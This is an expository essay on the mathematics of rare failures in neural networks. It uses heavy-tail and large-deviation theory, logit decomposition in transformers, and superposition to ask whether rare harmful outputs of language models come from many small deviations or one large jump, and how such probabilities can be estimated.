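# Do rare neural network failures come from many small deviations or one large one?

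## Rare failures as sums that cross a threshold

A neural network computes its output by adding up many contributions, and an unwanted output appears when the total in its favour passes a threshold. If that output is very rare, the total must be unusually large when it appears. Probability theorists distinguish two ways a sum of random terms can become unusually large: many terms can each be a little above average, or one term can be enormous while the rest stay ordinary. Whether the rare harmful outputs of language models arise in the first way or the second affects how engineers could detect them in advance and how tightly anyone can bound their probability.

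Adam Wierman's Caltech lecture *An Introduction to Heavy Tails for ML Researchers* illustrates the contrast with a class of 50 students whose heights add up to about 300 feet and whose Instagram followers add up to 1,025,000. The heights average six feet, so many of the students are probably just over six feet tall. No single student could explain the total, since even someone 8 feet 3 inches tall, the extreme Wierman shows, would add less than three feet more than an ordinary student. The follower total probably comes from one celebrity with about a million followers, which leaves about 500 for each of the other 49 students.

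Wierman calls the pattern in the heights the conspiracy principle, meaning that many small deviations happen to point the same way. The pattern in the followers is the catastrophe principle, also known as the principle of a single big jump. The largest-term share, the fraction of the excess over the mean that comes from the largest term, distinguishes the two patterns. It is close to 1 for the followers and small for the heights.

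Behind the contrast lies the tail of each distribution, meaning the probability of very large values. A light-tailed quantity, such as human height, has a tail that falls at least exponentially fast. A heavy-tailed quantity has a tail that falls more slowly than any exponential; formally, $e^{sx}\Pr(X > x)$ grows without limit for every $s > 0$. Medical spending is an everyday example. Nair, Wierman and Zwart, in *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*, open with a remark by the writer Clay Shirky that the most expensive fifth of patients account for four-fifths of health-care costs. The difference in speed is drastic. For an exponential distribution with mean 1, moving the threshold from 10 to 20 divides the probability of exceeding it by about 22,000. For a Pareto distribution, where $\Pr(X > x)$ is proportional to $x^{-\alpha}$, the same move with $\alpha = 2$ divides it by 4. (A single big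 jump requires a slightly stricter condition than a heavy tail.)

### What a language model computes

A language model continues a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In an example from Stanford lecture slides (2025), the text begins "So long and thanks for all". The model computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary, one word is chosen, here "the", and the process repeats with the longer text.

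Most such models are transformers, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe as the standard architecture for large language models. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each with two blocks. The attention block brings in information from other positions in the text. The other block, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), consists of simple units called neurons and works on one position at a time. The intermediate numbers that the network computes for a given input are its activations.

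Each block adds its output to the vector. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes it as the accumulated sum of the outputs of all the model's components. After the last layer, the model normalises the total by dividing the vector by the spread of its entries, so that its overall size no longer matters. It then multiplies the result by the unembedding, a matrix with one column per token, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) sets out. This gives each token in the vocabulary a score, called its logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities.

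Only differences between logits matter at that last step, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) derives that the difference between two logits equals the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities. If an unwanted token has a logit 5 lower than its rival's, it is about 150 times less probable.

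### The margin as a sum of components

The margin of an unwanted token is its logit minus the highest logit among all other tokens. A model that always picks the token with the highest logit fails on an input when the unwanted token's margin is above zero. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) uses nearly the same quantity, but subtracts the highest logit among all tokens, including the target, so the difference is zero exactly when the target token has the highest logit.

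Because the residual stream is a sum, the margin is one too. Write the final vector as $h = c_0 + c_1 + \dots + c_n$, where $c_0$ is the vector of the token itself and every other $c_i$ is the output of one block. Let $w_t$ and $w_r$ be the unembedding columns of the unwanted token and of its strongest rival. The common form of normalisation, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the entries, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, then multiplies by learned weights $\gamma$ and adds a learned offset. Substituting all this into the difference of the two logits gives

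$$m = b + \sum_{i=0}^{n} \frac{1}{\sigma}\,(w_t - w_r)\cdot(\gamma \odot \bar{c}_i),$$

where $\bar{c}_i$ is $c_i$ minus the mean of its own entries, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $b$ collects the learned offsets. Each term is a single number, and it measures how far one block pushes the model towards the unwanted token and away from the rival. These terms are the components of the margin.

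The terms are not fully separate, because $\sigma$ depends on every block. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) uses direct logit attribution, a common practice that holds $\sigma$ at its value on the given input so that each term depends on one block alone. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) applies the practice on a finer scale, splitting each attention term by attention head (one of several parallel units in the block) and by the position in the prompt from which the head drew its information.

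Suppose a margin has 50 components and averages −10. It reaches the threshold of zero if every component rises by 0.2, or if one component rises by 10 and the rest stay the same. A component can raise the margin either by raising the unwanted token's logit or by lowering the rival's. Raising the margin over one rival isn't enough if another rival still has a higher logit, because the unwanted token's logit must exceed that of every other token in the vocabulary, which has 48,262 tokens in Wu and Hilton's models.

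Some measurements of the terms exist, but they are for ordinary outputs. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) decomposed the logit difference in 50 small transformers that classify elliptic curves, a kind of equation from number theory. The mean absolute contribution of the later layer's MLP was 3.2 times that of the earlier MLP and 7.5 times that of an individual attention head. A component that is large on every input shifts the average margin, but the excess in a rare failure depends on how far each component departs from its own average, so these ratios do not establish a single big jump.

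In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) tested how accurate it is to hold $\sigma$ fixed in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. For each attention head, they compared the fixed-scale contribution with the change in the logit when they removed the head's output from the final vector and normalised again. Over 1,000 text sequences, the two figures differed on average by about 49% of the typical size of the true effect. After they fine-tuned the model to run without LayerNorm, the discrepancy was zero. So the sum gives the exact logit for one input, but only a rough estimate of what the logit would have been had one component been different.

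Normalisation also bounds the margin, because dividing by $\sigma$ shrinks the whole vector back to a standard length however large one block's output grows. No margin in such a network can therefore have a heavy tail in the strict sense, but its components may still behave like heavy-tailed quantities over the range that matters, where failures occur.

Later blocks also read what earlier blocks wrote. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains that changing the stream at one layer alters every later term in the sum, in ways no simple formula predicts. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) notes that a later head can amplify or cancel what an earlier one wrote, and that when it cancels it, the earlier head's direct term can even have the opposite sign to its true effect. An MLP can also turn an output that had no bearing on the answer into one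 that does. The components are therefore not independent draws like the students in Wierman's class, and one early deviation may reappear as many moderate later ones. Whether such a failure counts as a jump or a conspiracy depends on which components one adds up.

### Features and superposition

Blocks and heads are coarse units, and single neurons tend to respond to a mixture of unrelated things, so researchers who study what a network represents often work with features instead. A feature is a direction in the space of activations that corresponds to some interpretable property of the input or output, such as "this text is an acronym". Networks appear to store more features than their activation vectors have dimensions, which is called superposition. The directions then can't all be perpendicular, so an active feature adds a little unwanted signal, called interference, to the readings of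 others. In Wu and Hilton's models, for example, the unembedding has to distinguish 48,262 tokens using activation vectors with 512 entries, which allow only 512 mutually perpendicular directions.

The sum can also be written in terms of features. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained networks to stand in for a model's MLPs and express the MLPs' outputs through features. These networks have between 300,000 and 30 million features, of which about a hundred are active at any token position. When the attention patterns and normalisation factors are held fixed, the input to each feature is itself a sum of contributions from earlier features, the prompt's tokens and reconstruction errors. The feature switches on when this sum passes a threshold, so the question of one large term or many small ones applies to every feature as well as to the output. The decomposition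 is approximate. In an 18-layer test model, the largest stand-in agreed with the original's top token on about half of the test prompts.

### What varies: the input, the sampling or the weights

A failure probability means little until one says what is random, and studies differ on this.

Wu and Hilton vary only the input. They draw each token of the prompt independently from a specified distribution, and the model deterministically outputs its top-scoring token. A rare failure here comes from an unusual input, and the relevant sum is the margin, whose components change between prompts.

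In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) instead fix the prompt and let the model choose each token at random according to its probabilities, as deployed chatbots commonly do. For some prompts, a harmful answer appeared only after 10,000 or more samples. The natural sum here is over the answer's tokens, because the logarithm of an answer's probability is the sum of the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities. A harmful answer might need one very improbable token at the start, after which the remaining tokens are probable, or a long series of mildly improbable ones.

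Training is also random because it starts from random weights (the adjustable numbers inside the network). The same recipe run twice gives two different networks, so we can ask how often it produces one that fails on a given prompt. The rare bad runs are hard to see in published work. *Pretraining Curricula*, for instance, analyses only training runs whose networks reached at least 90% accuracy on both of its tasks, which suits its purpose but excludes the runs that went badly wrong.

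Wierman gives a reason to think that training could produce a heavier tail than the data has. In his toy example, stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts a single weight. Each step multiplies the weight by a random factor and adds a random amount. Under minor technical conditions, the weight ends up with a heavy-tailed distribution even if the randomness in the data is light-tailed. This result may not hold for a language model, which has far more weights.

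Failures can take different forms under these kinds of randomness. For example, one odd string in the prompt might drive a single component of a network to an extreme value. Over random prompts, that network's failures would be single big jumps. But when the prompt is fixed to an ordinary one without the string, the same network may still produce a harmful answer through a run of slightly unlikely tokens, which is a conspiracy. A finding about one source of randomness therefore may not hold for another.

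### Why very small probabilities matter

A model that rarely fails on any one query can still fail often in deployment, because users send so many queries. Angell and colleagues calculate that if each query has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output and users send a million queries a day, the expected number of harmful outputs is one per day. The chance of at least one on a given day is about 63%. Their footnote approximates this chance as 1, using a shortcut that holds only when the expected number is well below one. At a billion queries a day, the same rate gives an expected thousand harmful outputs daily.

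Wu and Hilton add that inputs almost absent from the training data may become common after training, and that an attacker may search for them.

A developer who samples a million outputs and sees no failure can't tell whether the failure probability is $10^{-10}$ or $10^{-20}$. At a billion queries a day, the first means a failure about every ten days, and the second means one in more than 200 million years. To tell them apart without vastly more samples, the developer has to extrapolate from the ordinary margins seen in testing to extreme ones, and the result depends heavily on the kind of tail the developer assumes.

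## How light and heavy tails produce a large sum

When the terms of a sum are independent and light-tailed, a few lines of algebra bound the probability of an extreme total and show how the individual terms behave when such a total occurs. Heavy-tailed terms require a different argument, which shows that one term dominates an extreme total.

### The Chernoff bound and Cramér's theorem

Let $S = X_1 + \dots + X_n$ be a sum of independent terms with the same distribution, and let $x$ be a threshold above the mean of $S$. Pick any number $s > 0$. The quantity $e^{s(S-x)}$ is at least 1 whenever $S \ge x$ and is positive otherwise, so its average can't be smaller than the probability that $S \ge x$. Because the terms are independent, the average of $e^{sS}$ is the product of $n$ identical averages, and so

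$$\Pr(S \ge x) \le e^{-sx} M(s)^n, \qquad M(s) = E[e^{sX}].$$

The function $M$ is the moment generating function of a single term. Now write $x = na$, where $a$ is the average that the terms must reach, and let $\lambda(s) = \ln M(s)$. The right-hand side becomes $e^{-n(sa - \lambda(s))}$. Since the inequality holds for every positive $s$, the best choice is the $s$ that makes the right-hand side smallest. This gives the Chernoff bound:

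$$\Pr(S \ge na) \le e^{-nI(a)}, \qquad I(a) = \max_s \{sa - \lambda(s)\}.$$

The rate function $I(a)$ is the exponential rate at which the probability of reaching an average of $a$ falls as the number of terms grows. It is zero when $a$ equals the mean $\mu$ of a term, and for nearby values it is close to $(a-\mu)^2/2\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a term.

By Cramér's theorem, $-\frac{1}{n}\ln \Pr(S \ge na)$ approaches $I(a)$ as $n$ grows, so the exponent in this bound is correct. The bound may still be several times too large, but this factor does not grow exponentially with $n$. The theorem's prediction can be accurate even for moderate $n$. Smith (2025), in *Subleading-order theory for condensation transitions in large deviations*, computed the exact distribution of a sum of 31 terms whose density falls like $e^{-x^{3/2}}$, and the prediction agreed with it very well.

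These arguments don't work when $X$ is heavy-tailed, because $M(s)$ is then infinite for every $s > 0$, and so is the Chernoff bound.

### Exponential tilting

The best $s$ in the Chernoff bound has a meaning of its own. Exponential tilting multiplies the density $p(x)$ of a term by $e^{sx}$, which makes large values more common, and then divides by $M(s)$ so that the probabilities again add up to 1:

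$$p_s(x) = \frac{e^{sx}\,p(x)}{M(s)}.$$

The mean of the tilted distribution is the derivative $\lambda'(s)$, which rises with $s$. The expression $sa - \lambda(s)$ is largest where $\lambda'(s) = a$, so the best $s$ makes the rare average $a$ the mean of the tilted distribution.

The core of the proof of Cramér's theorem is undoing the reweighting to recover the original probability. An outcome with total $S$ is $e^{-sS}M(s)^n$ times as probable under the original distribution as under the tilted one, and at $S = na$ this factor equals $e^{-nI(a)}$. A total near $na$ is typical under the tilted distribution, so this factor accounts for nearly all of its rarity under the original one.

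Tilting also explains why many small deviations produce the large sum. It multiplies the probability of every outcome with the same total by the same factor, so the relative odds among those outcomes don't change. Given a total of $na$, the terms therefore have the same distribution whether they were drawn from $p$ or from $p_s$. A total of $na$ is typical under $p_s$, so each term looks like an ordinary draw from $p_s$. For example, suppose 1,000 tosses of a fair coin give 600 heads. The tilted distribution is a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, and the sequence looks like 1,000 tosses of that coin, with the extra heads spread throughout.

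In *Clustering of Large Deviations Events in Heavy-Tailed Moving Average Processes*, Wang and Samorodnitsky (2025) describe the conspiracy principle as the random inputs all behaving as if they came from a "wrong" distribution.

### A Gaussian sum six standard deviations out

The sum of 100 independent standard normal terms has a standard deviation of 10, so a total above 60 is a six-standard-deviation event, with a probability of about $10^{-9}$. For a standard normal term, $\lambda(s) = s^2/2$ and $I(a) = a^2/2$. A total of 60 is an average of $a = 0.6$ per term, so the Chernoff bound is $e^{-100 I(0.6)} = e^{-18}$, or about $1.5 \times 10^{-8}$, roughly 15 times the true value.

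Tilting a normal distribution shifts its mean without changing its variance. When the total is above 60, each term behaves almost like a normal variable with mean 0.6 and variance 1. These totals average about 61.6, since most are only slightly above 60.

The largest of 100 standard normal terms is usually around 2.5, and the shift raises it to about 3.1. A term of that size accounts for 5% of the excess. The total is a one-in-a-billion event, but a largest term above 3.1 occurs in about one ordinary sample in eleven, so no single term shows that the total is rare.

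### One dominant term without heavy tails

The terms so far had identical distributions. Suppose instead that $S = \sum_i w_i Z_i$, where the $Z_i$ are independent standard normal variables and the weights $w_i$ differ. Tilting by $e^{sS}$ multiplies the density of $Z_i$ by $e^{s w_i z}$, which moves its mean from 0 to $s w_i$. Its contribution to the sum, $w_i Z_i$, then averages $s w_i^2$. These contributions must add up to the required total, so on average term $i$ supplies the share

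$$\frac{w_i^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}.$$

Each term's share of the excess is proportional to the square of its weight, because tilting shifts a heavily weighted term further and each unit of shift adds more to the sum. If one term has weight 10 and 99 others have weight 1, the first supplies 100/199 of the excess, about half. With a weight of 30, it supplies 90%. Every term in these sums is Gaussian, so a largest-term share near 1 does not prove that the tails are heavy.

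This case also differs from a single big jump in two other ways. First, the Gaussian share is the same at every threshold, whereas in a sum of heavy-tailed terms the largest term's share approaches 1 as the threshold rises. Second, the same term always dominates, and we can identify it in advance from ordinary data, because $w_i^2/\sum_j w_j^2$ is also the fraction of the sum's ordinary variance that comes from term $i$. In a sum of identically distributed heavy-tailed terms, any term may be the large one.

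For light-tailed terms that are not Gaussian, a small tilt still shifts each term by about $s$ times its variance, so the formula holds approximately for moderately large totals if variances replace the squared weights. For larger totals, the shares depend on the exact shape of each term's distribution.

### Subexponential terms and the single big jump

The stricter condition that a single big jump requires is subexponentiality. Foss and Richards (2010), in *On Sums of Conditionally Independent Subexponential Random Variables*, give the standard definition. A distribution on the positive numbers is subexponential if, for two independent draws,

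$$\frac{\Pr(X_1 + X_2 > x)}{\Pr(X_1 > x)} \to 2 \quad \text{as } x \to \infty.$$

The number 2 counts the ways in which one term can exceed $x$ on its own. To see why, split the event into cases:

$$\Pr(X_1 + X_2 > x) = \Pr(X_1 > x) + \Pr(X_2 > x) - P_2(x) + P_1(x).$$

Here $P_2(x)$ is the probability that both terms exceed $x$, and $P_1(x)$ is the probability that the sum exceeds $x$ although neither term does. For independent terms, $P_2(x)$ is the square of $\Pr(X > x)$, so it quickly becomes negligible as $x$ grows. The definition therefore amounts to requiring that $P_1(x)$ is negligible too, which means that a large sum almost always includes a term that exceeds $x$ by itself.

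Two properties of the distribution ensure that when two terms add up to more than a large $x$, one of them almost always exceeds $x$ by itself. The first is a long tail, which means that for some allowance $h(x)$ that grows without limit, $\Pr(X > x - h(x))$ and $\Pr(X > x)$ become nearly equal. For a Pareto distribution, $h(x) = \sqrt{x}$ works. Suppose neither term exceeds $x$. If the smaller term is below $h(x)$, the larger one must lie between $x - h(x)$ and $x$, which the long tail makes much less likely than exceeding $x$. Otherwise both terms are between $h(x)$ and $x$, and the second property is that two such terms add up to more than $x$ with negligible probability.

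Repeating the argument one term at a time extends the result to $n$ terms:

$$\Pr(S > x) \sim n\Pr(X > x) \sim \Pr(\max_i X_i > x),$$

where $\sim$ means that the ratio tends to 1 as $x$ grows. The second step follows because the largest term stays below $x$ with probability $(1 - \Pr(X > x))^n$, which is close to $1 - n\Pr(X > x)$. As *Large deviations for random walks under subexponentiality* explains, the factor $n$ appears because the jump may occur at any of the $n$ steps. For positive terms, a largest term above $x$ forces the sum above $x$. So the theorem also means that, given a sum above $x$, the probability that one term alone exceeds $x$ approaches 1.

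Some heavy-tailed distributions are not subexponential. One example is a lottery that pays $2^k$ with probability $2^{-k}$ for $k = 1, 2, 3, \dots$, so its tail falls in steps. Two tickets together pay more than $2^k$ whenever either pays at least $2^k$, and this is about four times as probable as one ticket paying more than $2^k$. For a subexponential distribution, the ratio would approach 2. Such cases are artificial, and the usual heavy-tailed families, including the Pareto, are subexponential.

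### A Pareto sum six standard deviations out

Now take 100 independent terms with $\Pr(X > x) = x^{-3}$ for $x \ge 1$. Each has mean 1.5 and variance 0.75, so the sum has mean 150 and standard deviation 8.66. The threshold is six standard deviations, or 52, above the mean, at 202.

The sum exceeds this threshold with probability roughly $8 \times 10^{-4}$. Typically, 99 of the terms add up to about 148.5, so the remaining term has to reach about 53.5. The chance that one of the 100 terms does so is about $100 \times 53.5^{-3}$, or $6.5 \times 10^{-4}$. Ordinary variation in the other terms changes how large that term must be, and on balance this raises the estimate to nearly $8 \times 10^{-4}$. For the Gaussian sum, the probability of crossing the same relative threshold was $10^{-9}$, several hundred thousand times smaller.

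When the Pareto sum crosses the threshold, its largest term accounts for about 90% of the excess on average, compared with 5% in the Gaussian case.

Using the excess in the formula rather than the whole total makes a large difference here. Setting $x = 202$ directly in $n\Pr(X > x)$ gives $1.2 \times 10^{-5}$, about 60 times too small, because it leaves out what the other 99 terms contribute. This is consistent with the theorem, because the two versions agree when $x$ is very large compared with the mean of the sum, and 202 is not.

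The variance in this example is finite, so the central limit theorem applies and typical totals are approximately Gaussian. Vezzani, Barkai and Burioni (2019) point out in *The Single Big Jump Principle in Physical Modelling* that power-law sums still obey the big-jump formula, because the central limit theorem describes typical totals and not rare ones. A bell-shaped histogram of ordinary totals is therefore compatible with rare totals that come from many small deviations or from one large one.

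### Where the boundary lies

Distributions whose tails fall like $e^{-x^\beta}$ run from heavy to light as $\beta$ increases, so they show where one regime gives way to the other. Define the cost of an event as minus the logarithm of its probability. One term that reaches $x$ costs about $x^\beta$. Two terms that reach $x/2$ each cost

$$2\left(\frac{x}{2}\right)^\beta = 2^{1-\beta}\,x^\beta.$$

If $\beta > 1$, the factor $2^{1-\beta}$ is below 1, so a large total is more likely to come from two equal terms than from one. Dividing the total equally among $n$ terms multiplies the negative log-probability by $n^{1-\beta}$, so the most likely way to reach the total involves as many terms as possible. For Gaussian tails, where $\beta = 2$, two terms halve the negative log-probability and 100 terms reduce it to a hundredth.

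If $\beta < 1$, splitting a large sum across several terms is less probable than a single jump. With $\beta = 1/2$, an equal split between two terms multiplies the negative log-probability by $\sqrt{2}$. For example, a single jump with a negative log-probability of 20 has a probability of about $2 \times 10^{-9}$. The equal split has a negative log-probability of 28.3, which makes it about 4,000 times less probable. This ratio grows as the threshold rises.

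At $\beta = 1$, every division of a given total between two terms is equally probable. For exponential terms with mean 1, the joint density at $y$ and $x - y$ is $e^{-y}e^{-(x-y)} = e^{-x}$, which doesn't depend on $y$. The larger term therefore supplies three-quarters of the total on average. With 100 exponential terms, the largest supplies only about 5% on average. The exponential distribution is light-tailed, and in a sum of many terms it behaves like the Gaussian.

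Simulations support this boundary in more complicated settings. *Rare events in stochastic processes with sub-exponential distributions* (Burioni and Vezzani, 2019) studies a particle that moves at constant speed and picks a new direction at random after each step. The duration of each step follows a Weibull distribution, whose tail has the form $e^{-x^\beta}$. For $\beta$ below 1, the probability of a very large displacement matched a calculation that kept only the longest step. For $\beta$ above 1, the displacements followed ordinary large-deviation theory.

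Hamdi, Burov and Barkai (2024), in *Laplace's first law of errors applied to diffusive motion*, modelled a particle that waits for a random time before each jump, with jump lengths whose density falls like $e^{-|x|^\beta}$ up to a scale factor. At $\beta = 1.1$, just on the light-tailed side of the boundary, their explicit formula for extreme displacements was accurate only very far into the tail. Finding the best tilt numerically removed the problem. Tilting therefore still works this close to the boundary, but the convenient approximations to it become less accurate.

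### The Gaussian range and the condensation transition

The single-big-jump theorem describes totals above some threshold, which depends on the distribution. According to *Beyond the Big Jump* (2026), a sum of many heavy-tailed terms follows the Gaussian law of the central limit theorem up to a certain scale. Above that scale, a single big jump dominates. Physicists call this change a condensation transition, because a significant fraction of the total "condenses" into one term.

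The transition comes from a competition between two costs. Suppose that the tail falls like $e^{-x^\beta}$ with $\beta < 1$ and that the sum has to exceed its mean by $\Delta$. One term can jump by $j$ while the others cover the remaining $\Delta - j$ through ordinary Gaussian variation. The combined cost, in the form that Smith derives, is

$$j^\beta + \frac{(\Delta - j)^2}{2n\sigma^2}.$$

The most probable way to reach the total is the $j$ that minimises this expression. For moderate $\Delta$ the minimum is at $j = 0$, and the excess comes from many small deviations even though every term is heavy-tailed. A small jump does not help, because $j^\beta$ rises very steeply from zero while the saving on the second term is gradual. A large jump becomes worthwhile only when $\Delta$ passes a critical value:

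$$\Delta_c = \frac{2-\beta}{2(1-\beta)}\,\bigl[2(1-\beta)\,n\sigma^2\bigr]^{1/(2-\beta)}.$$

At the critical excess $\Delta_c$, the best $j$ jumps from zero to $\frac{2(1-\beta)}{2-\beta}\Delta_c$. In the leading-order theory, the largest term's share of the excess therefore jumps from almost nothing to $\frac{2(1-\beta)}{2-\beta}$, then climbs towards 1 as the excess grows. When $\beta = 1/2$, the share is two-thirds just after the jump and about 90% at twice the critical excess.

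Smith's numerical example has 201 terms with density proportional to $e^{-\sqrt{|x|}}$. The critical excess is about 1,250, or eight standard deviations of the sum. In the Pareto example, the one-jump probability overtakes the Gaussian one at a little over two standard deviations. Totals four standard deviations out therefore come mostly from single jumps in the Pareto sum but mostly from many small deviations in Smith's. The most extreme totals come from one term in both sums, so evidence about moderately rare failures does not settle how the rarest ones arise.

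The transition is less sharp in practice than the formula suggests. Near the critical point both routes have similar probabilities, so some extreme totals come from one jump and others from many small deviations. Smith found that the leading-order formula can be wrong there by several orders of magnitude, even for $n$ as large as 10,000. In the 201-term example it severely underestimated the probability of events that could realistically occur. He instead added the probabilities of the two routes, each with correction terms, and the result closely matched the exact distribution.

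For other heavy-tailed distributions, the big-jump formula starts to hold at different points. *Large deviations for random walks under subexponentiality* identifies two effects that determine this point. One usually dominates, but which one depends on the distribution.

### Events that need several jumps

A single jump can't cause some rare events. Rhee's *On Heavy-Tailed Rare Event Analysis* gives the example of an insurer that passes on the part of any claim above a fixed cap to another company. If the insurer fails when its losses reach 2.5 times the cap, one or two claims can't ruin it, so ruin requires three large claims.

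Rhee showed, in work with Blanchet and Zwart, that in general the probability of an event depends on the smallest number of jumps that can produce it. For $n$ terms with tail $x^{-(\alpha+1)}$, and a threshold and cap that grow in proportion to $n$, an event that needs at least $k$ jumps has a probability of order $n^{-\alpha k}$. With $\alpha = 2$ and $n = 100$, one jump gives $10^{-4}$ and three jumps give $10^{-12}$, apart from constant factors. The cap makes ruin much less probable when claims are heavy-tailed, but it makes no difference when they are light-tailed, because ruin then comes from many modest claims that are each below the cap.

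These events fall between the two regimes. In the insurer's case, the largest claim supplies between a third and two-fifths of the loss, far more than in a conspiracy but far less than in a single big jump. A network could fail this way if its components behave like heavy-tailed quantities up to some maximum that is smaller than the excess a failure requires. If the maximum is well above that excess, it has little effect, and a single jump remains the most likely way for the network to fail.

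The number of jumps an event needs depends on its shape as well as its size. One of Rhee's examples is a financial option that pays only if a price first drops below one level and later ends above a higher one. The most likely way for this to happen is one downward jump and one upward jump. Similarly, a margin that becomes positive only when two rival tokens both fall in score would need two jumps, unless a single component lowers both.

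### Dependent terms

The components of a margin are not independent, because later blocks of a network take the outputs of earlier blocks as input. If the terms are jointly Gaussian, this dependence changes each term's share of the excess but leaves the sum in the same regime. Given an extreme total, term $X_i$ contributes an average fraction $\mathrm{Cov}(X_i, S)/\mathrm{Var}(S)$ of the excess, which reduces to the weighted-share formula when the terms are independent. A term that tends to cancel the others can have a negative share.

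With heavy tails, strong dependence between terms can mean that a large sum no longer comes from a single big jump. Foss and Richards note the extreme case in which two terms are always equal, so each contributes exactly half of any large sum. They then ask how much dependence the theorem can tolerate when the terms are independent given some shared source of randomness. The theorem still holds if the probability that the shared source makes several terms large together is small compared with $\Pr(X > x)$, the probability of one big jump. A shared random factor that multiplies every term can violate this condition, because a single extreme value of the factor enlarges all of them.

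If one term is subexponential and the other has a light enough tail, their sum has the same tail as the subexponential term, however strongly the two depend on each other. When the subexponential term is Pareto, any light-tailed second term is light enough.

Often one random input causes a large sum, but no single term dominates the sum because the input's effect is spread over several terms. Wang and Samorodnitsky (2025) prove this for moving averages, in which each value is a weighted sum of independent noise inputs from different times. They assume that the noise has power-law tails and that the weights fade quickly, which they call short memory. As $n$ grows, if the average over a window of $n$ consecutive values is extreme, exactly one noise input is responsible, and it is equally likely to fall anywhere in the window. For example, if each value is the average of the last ten inputs,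 one input of 600 adds 60 to each of ten consecutive values. The largest-term share is then about 10% when measured over the values and close to 100% when measured over the inputs.

With heavy tails, a single extreme input can also cause consecutive failures. If the window slides forward one step at a time, its average stays extreme until that input drops out, so the number of consecutive extreme windows is comparable to the window length $n$. With light tails, the corresponding cluster stays finite as $n$ grows.

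Physicists have extended the big-jump calculation to other dependent processes. Vezzani and colleagues isolate the one extreme draw and then account for every way it affects the outcome. In one of their models, a particle bounces among randomly spaced obstacles. The rare event comes from one unusually wide gap, but the particle may cross that gap several times, so its final position can differ greatly from the gap's width. Burioni and Vezzani caution that the method does not yet have a rigorous general version.

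The most recent of these papers, *Clustering of Large Deviations in Heavy-Tailed Moving Averages* (Wang and Samorodnitsky, 2026), covers weights that fade so slowly that their sum diverges. A single noise input still causes the extreme average, but its location is no longer uniform, and the clusters last longer. The input may precede the window by a time comparable to the window's length. If the weights are all positive, such an input raises every value in the window by a modest amount, so to someone who sees only those values, the extreme average looks like the result of many small deviations.

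## How the answer depends on what counts as a component

Researchers can divide the same neural network activations by neuron, feature, layer or path through the network, just as they can choose between noise inputs and averaged values. The choice does not change the failure or its probability, but it can change the largest-term share from nearly 0 to 1.

### Rotating the coordinates

An activation vector usually comes as a list of numbers, one per neuron, but the same vector also has coordinates along any other set of perpendicular directions. Suppose it has 4,096 entries, each with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that a feature direction has unit length and that each of its entries is 1/64 or −1/64. If the activation along that direction rises by 30, every entry moves by 30/64, or 0.47 standard deviations. In a description by feature, one number has made an enormous jump. In a description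 by neuron, 4,096 numbers have each moved by less than half a standard deviation, and none of them looks unusual. (Researchers have linked particular directions in activation space to harmful behaviour in real models.)

Normalisation aside, the margin is a weighted sum of the final vector's entries, $m = w \cdot x$, where $w$ is the difference between two unembedding columns. If we choose axes so that the first one points along $w$, the margin has a single term, whose share is 100% for every failure of every network. With other axes, all 4,096 weights are equal and no term stands out. The largest term's share is therefore informative only if we have an independent reason to prefer one set of axes.

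If the activations are Gaussian with the same spread in every direction, the data give no reason to prefer one set of axes over another. The density of a vector of independent standard normal entries is proportional to $e^{-|x|^2/2}$, which depends only on the vector's length. Rotating the axes doesn't change the length, so the new coordinates are also independent standard normals. Each term's average share of the excess is still proportional to its squared weight, but a rotation can turn the weights into any others with the same sum of squares, so every division of the excess is equally correct.

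Other distributions do single out a set of axes. Suppose the coordinates are independent with tails that fall like $e^{-|x|^\beta}$, and compare two vectors of length $r$. A vector along one axis costs $r^\beta$, where cost again means minus the logarithm of the probability. A vector halfway between two axes has two coordinates of $r/\sqrt{2}$ and costs

$$2\left(\frac{r}{\sqrt{2}}\right)^\beta = 2^{1-\beta/2}\,r^\beta.$$

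Suppose the coordinates are independent and their tails decay like $\exp(-|x|^\beta)$. For $\beta = 1/2$, the negative log-probability of reaching a large length through equal deviations in two coordinates is about 1.68 times that of reaching it through one, so extremely long vectors lie close to an axis. The two values are equal only at $\beta = 2$, the Gaussian case. The Darmois–Skitovich theorem implies that if independent coordinates are not Gaussian, any rotation that mixes them makes them dependent. This is a reason to prefer the independent coordinates when they exist, since in any other basis a change in one underlying variable moves thousands of numbers in a fixed pattern.

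The architecture can also favour certain axes. An MLP applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so rotating the neuron basis before that step would generally change the output. The residual stream has much less of a preferred basis. If not for the entry-by-entry steps in LayerNorm, rotating the stream and every matrix that reads from it or writes to it would leave the model's output unchanged.

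### Products across layers

Networks multiply as well as add. Take three independent standard normal factors, one per layer, and ask how their product can exceed a large number $x$. The cost of the values $z_1, z_2, z_3$ is $(z_1^2 + z_2^2 + z_3^2)/2$. Among all triples whose product is $x$, this is smallest when the three factors have the same size, $x^{1/3}$. The smallest cost is therefore $\frac{3}{2}x^{2/3}$, and

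$$\Pr(Z_1 Z_2 Z_3 > x) \approx e^{-\frac{3}{2}x^{2/3}}$$

apart from factors that change more slowly. At $x = 27$ each factor is about 3, and the cost is 13.5. If one factor reached 27 and the other two stayed at 1, the cost would be 365.5. The exponential alone gives $1.4 \times 10^{-6}$ at this point, while the true probability is about $2 \times 10^{-7}$.

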